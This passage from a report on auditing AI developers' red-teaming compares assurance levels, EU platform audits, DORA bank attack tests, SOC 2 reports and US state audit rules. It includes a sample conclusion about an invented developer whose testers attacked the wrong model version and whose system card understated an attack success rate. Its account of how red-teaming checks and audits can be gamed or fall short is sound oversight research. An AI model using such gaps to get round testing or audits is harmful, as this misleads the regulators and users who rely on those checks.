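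If an auditor reports only that it was "unable to conclude", a developer that deleted its logs might also look better than one whose logs revealed a mistake. If a few records are missing, the auditor can count each one as a deviation. If most are missing, it has to say that it cannot judge, and explain whether the developer lost, destroyed or refused to share the evidence.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

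Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state positively that a company did or did not meet a requirement. The European Commission's rules describe this as a "high but not absolute" level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and reviewing documents, and reports only whether anything it saw suggested a breach. These levels do not match the AI Assurance Levels exactly, because the latter also depend on the auditor's access.

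In the seventh release, the team attacked the wrong version 300 times. An auditor giving limited assurance might have read the exercise report, interviewed the testers and written, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the team attacked the wrong version." That would have been an honest statement about the auditor's work. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would have compared the report with the serving log.

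One report can give both reasonable and limited assurance. In the example of the invented developer, the auditor can give reasonable assurance about the exercises it traced, but only limited assurance that the developer recorded every exercise, because the auditor searched invoices and calendars for unrecorded ones and might have missed some.

### A sample conclusion

The conclusion on the invented developer could read as follows:

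> We examined whether the developer met five criteria from its red-teaming procedure in the year to 31 August 2026. Unless we say otherwise, we give reasonable assurance. The developer met the criteria on scope and time. It met the criteria on version and people, with exceptions. In the seventh release, only 100 of 400 attempts to get help with cyberattacks were made on the final version. Nine of 240 exercises included someone who had helped to train the model, and two of those nine were the only test of their risk area for that release. The developer did not meet the criterion on critical findings. For six of the 20 critical findings, no independent tester had confirmed a fix before release. In our own tests of the latest release, attacks based on four other critical findings succeeded. The system card for the seventh release gives a success rate of 3 per cent for the final version, but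 the correct figure is 9 per cent. The evidence does not support the claims of "full coverage" in the ninth release or "resistant to fraud" in the tenth. We give only limited assurance that the list of 240 exercises is complete. We did not assess whether the procedure requires enough testing or whether the models are safe. Our conclusions do not cover later releases.

The auditor should tell the developer about the four working attacks as soon as it finds them, rather than wait for the report.

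### Audits of online platforms

The closest large-scale precedent is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. If they can't reach one, they have to explain why.

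Under the European Commission's rules, "positive with comments" means the platform complied with the obligation. The comments only suggest improvements or question the benchmarks the platform set for itself, so the result is not the same as "met with exceptions". A platform that broke a rule for part of the year could get a negative conclusion, with a note that it complied for the rest.

A single negative conclusion also makes the overall opinion negative. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 of the 21 platforms with published reports in the 2025 second round received a negative overall opinion. Yet only 6 per cent of conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11 per cent in the first round. A reader who saw only the overall opinions could not distinguish a platform that failed one obligation from one that failed ten. This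 is a good reason for an auditor of red teaming to report on each criterion separately.

The percentages come from KPMG, which audits some of the platforms. The positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100 per cent in each round, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Some of the fall in negative results could therefore have come from auditors declining to judge.

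Auditors reached negative conclusions more often on precise rules than on vague ones. In the second round, KPMG found that 43 per cent of reports contained a negative conclusion on the rule that platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. The duties to assess and reduce broad risks to society, such as threats to public health or civic debate, are vaguer. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for meeting these duties. Only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative conclusions on them.

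X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reported that the company had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation and advertising contributed to these risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO reached no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was investigating, which was in line with guidance from an industry group BDO belongs to.

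The practice continued in the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG declined to judge TikTok's protection of minors and Deloitte excluded seven areas for the online shop Shein. The auditors argued that regulators might hold relevant evidence that they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear being sued if a regulator later disagrees with them. An auditor who may be missing evidence should add a warning but still report any conclusion that its own evidence supports. By the auditors' reasoning, an auditor of OpenAI could decline to judge its test environment because California has sued over it, just when readers would most want an independent view.

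Changing auditors does not always produce a gentler report. KPMG audited the online marketplace AliExpress in the first round. By the third round, FTI was the auditor, and it found AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough.

Several of the platform rules would suit red teaming, including the requirements that auditors justify their sample sizes, attach their contract with the company, and check that the figures it must publish contain no misleading errors or omissions. Auditing red teaming is also easier in one respect, because a rule to test the final version is much clearer than a duty to reduce harm to civic debate. But the hypothetical developer releases a new model about once a month, so an annual report will describe products that customers may no longer use.

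### Attack tests at banks

Under another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), some financial firms must undergo tests that resemble red teaming more closely. Testers attack a firm's live systems as a real criminal or hostile state might. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) describes the process. An outside provider studies the firm's likely attackers. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks, and most of the firm's staff are not told. Afterwards the testers and the firm's defenders replay the attack together.

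A public authority follows every stage of the test and approves, among other things, the choice of testers. At the end, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for fixing them, and documents showing that the test met the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met them. The attestation certifies how the firm ran the test, so a bank could receive one even if its testers broke into every system they tried. According to Springlex's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), the lead authority issues the attestation when several take part. That arrangement would suit an AI model that institutes in several countries had tested together.

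Under the text of the Act on Springlex (2022), a firm may use its own testers but must hire external ones for every third test. The most significant banks must always use external testers. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, critical firms should expect such a test every three years. A firm that mostly used its own staff could therefore go about nine years between external tests. The invented developer would make 108 releases in that time at its present rate.

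The authority's presence is the most useful part of this system for AI. An official who approved the plan and followed the test would probably have noticed that the seventh release's testers were attacking the wrong version. But 12 weeks of attacks would not fit between monthly releases, and government AI institutes generally test at the developer's invitation. Developers could reserve full tests for major new models and run shorter tests on updates.

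A remediation plan also shows only what a firm intends to do. Under its wider testing rules, the Austrian regulator expects firms to prove that they have dealt with the weaknesses. The equivalent proof in red teaming is an independent retest.

### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is the American accounting profession's examination of controls at companies that handle other firms' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to 12 months. It lists each control, the auditor's test and any exceptions, so a customer might read that two of 25 departing employees had kept their passwords for too long.

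This format would work well for red-teaming controls such as sign-offs, access to logs and rules on who may close a finding, but less well for the attacks themselves. An accountant could confirm that two managers had signed every exercise report without being able to tell whether the testers had tried anything difficult. The company also writes its own controls and chooses much of the scope, so two companies with clean reports may have promised very different things.

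Companies may be able to reuse this work in California. According to Mondaq, SB 813, the law on voluntary credentials for auditors, directs the state to accept earlier audits with substantially similar requirements, possibly including SOC 2, after a comparison to identify gaps. For red teaming, those gaps are likely to be large.

### What Illinois and California require in the report

The Illinois General Assembly and the California legislature, whose bill CalMatters publishes, have set different requirements for audit reports.

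| Subject | Illinois (SB 315) | California (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on safety frameworks | The results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards |
| Problems | Material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations | Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate |
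| Controls | A detailed assessment, including the role and powers of the senior staff responsible | Covered only as part of the results |
| Scope and limits | The methods and the nature of the information reviewed | Scope, objectives, anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in evidence or access |
| Auditors | Names, conflicts of interest and how the firm manages them | No equivalent |
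| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the law |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report | No duty to publish; the auditor gives the report to the company |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed and for five more years | The auditor keeps the report and supporting documents for at least 10 years |

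Licensed accountants can meet California's content rules by covering the required subjects and following their own professional standards.

The Illinois Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviation", so auditors will have to set their own thresholds and should publish them. An auditor applying the test to the invented developer's procedure would probably find that the developer had not substantially complied, because it failed to verify fixes for almost a third of its critical findings. Another auditor might disagree, pointing to the four criteria the developer met fully or with exceptions.

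An Illinois developer may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. It also sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act entitles those officials only to a redacted copy, even if they ask to see the report.

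### Do audits lend false comfort?

Some critics fear that audits make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies. Readers can, for example, mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Desai, who runs an audit firm, warns that customers may do this when major risks fall outside the audit's scope. The developer in the sample conclusion could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor found it "met the criteria on scope and time".

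Stating the exclusions prominently helps people who read the report, but many others will see only a headline or the developer's summary, which Illinois makes the developer responsible for publishing. Illinois also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, which offers some protection. An auditor could go further by requiring in its contract that any summary list every unmet criterion and everything the auditor did not assess.

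Heavy redaction is harder to deal with, because a company could remove the details that show how serious a failure was and leave a reassuring list of procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would inform the people who can order a fix, but the public would still have to trust them, and a board is part of the company under audit. Giving regulators the full report would be more useful to outsiders, but the Illinois Act does not guarantee regulators access to it. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. An auditor could also read the redacted version before publication and state whether it still represents the conclusions fairly.

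The criticism that audits are box-ticking has the most evidence. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* criticises auditors for limited testing and for failing to set proper criteria. Albert argues that even FTI's critical report on X could encourage companies to perfect their paperwork while neglecting safety. That danger is real, but FTI did expose specific gaps in X's work. Checking documents can be worthwhile when it reveals that a company cannot produce one it claims to have.

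Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such inspections can catch dishonest or careless work. Albert notes that Britain's regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. But inspectors usually check whether an auditor followed the profession's standards, so a superficial audit will pass if those standards require only documents. Standards for red-teaming audits would have to require technical work too, such as regrading answers and trying new variants of old attacks.

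People can also keep relying on a conclusion after the evidence for it is out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a conclusion expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true. The invented developer might publish its thirteenth release in September, before the auditor had finished writing about the first 12. The auditor could attach each conclusion to a model's version code and filter settings, and the developer could mark the conclusion as expired whenever either changed. Outsiders usually cannot see those settings, so somebody independent would have to check that the developer did this.
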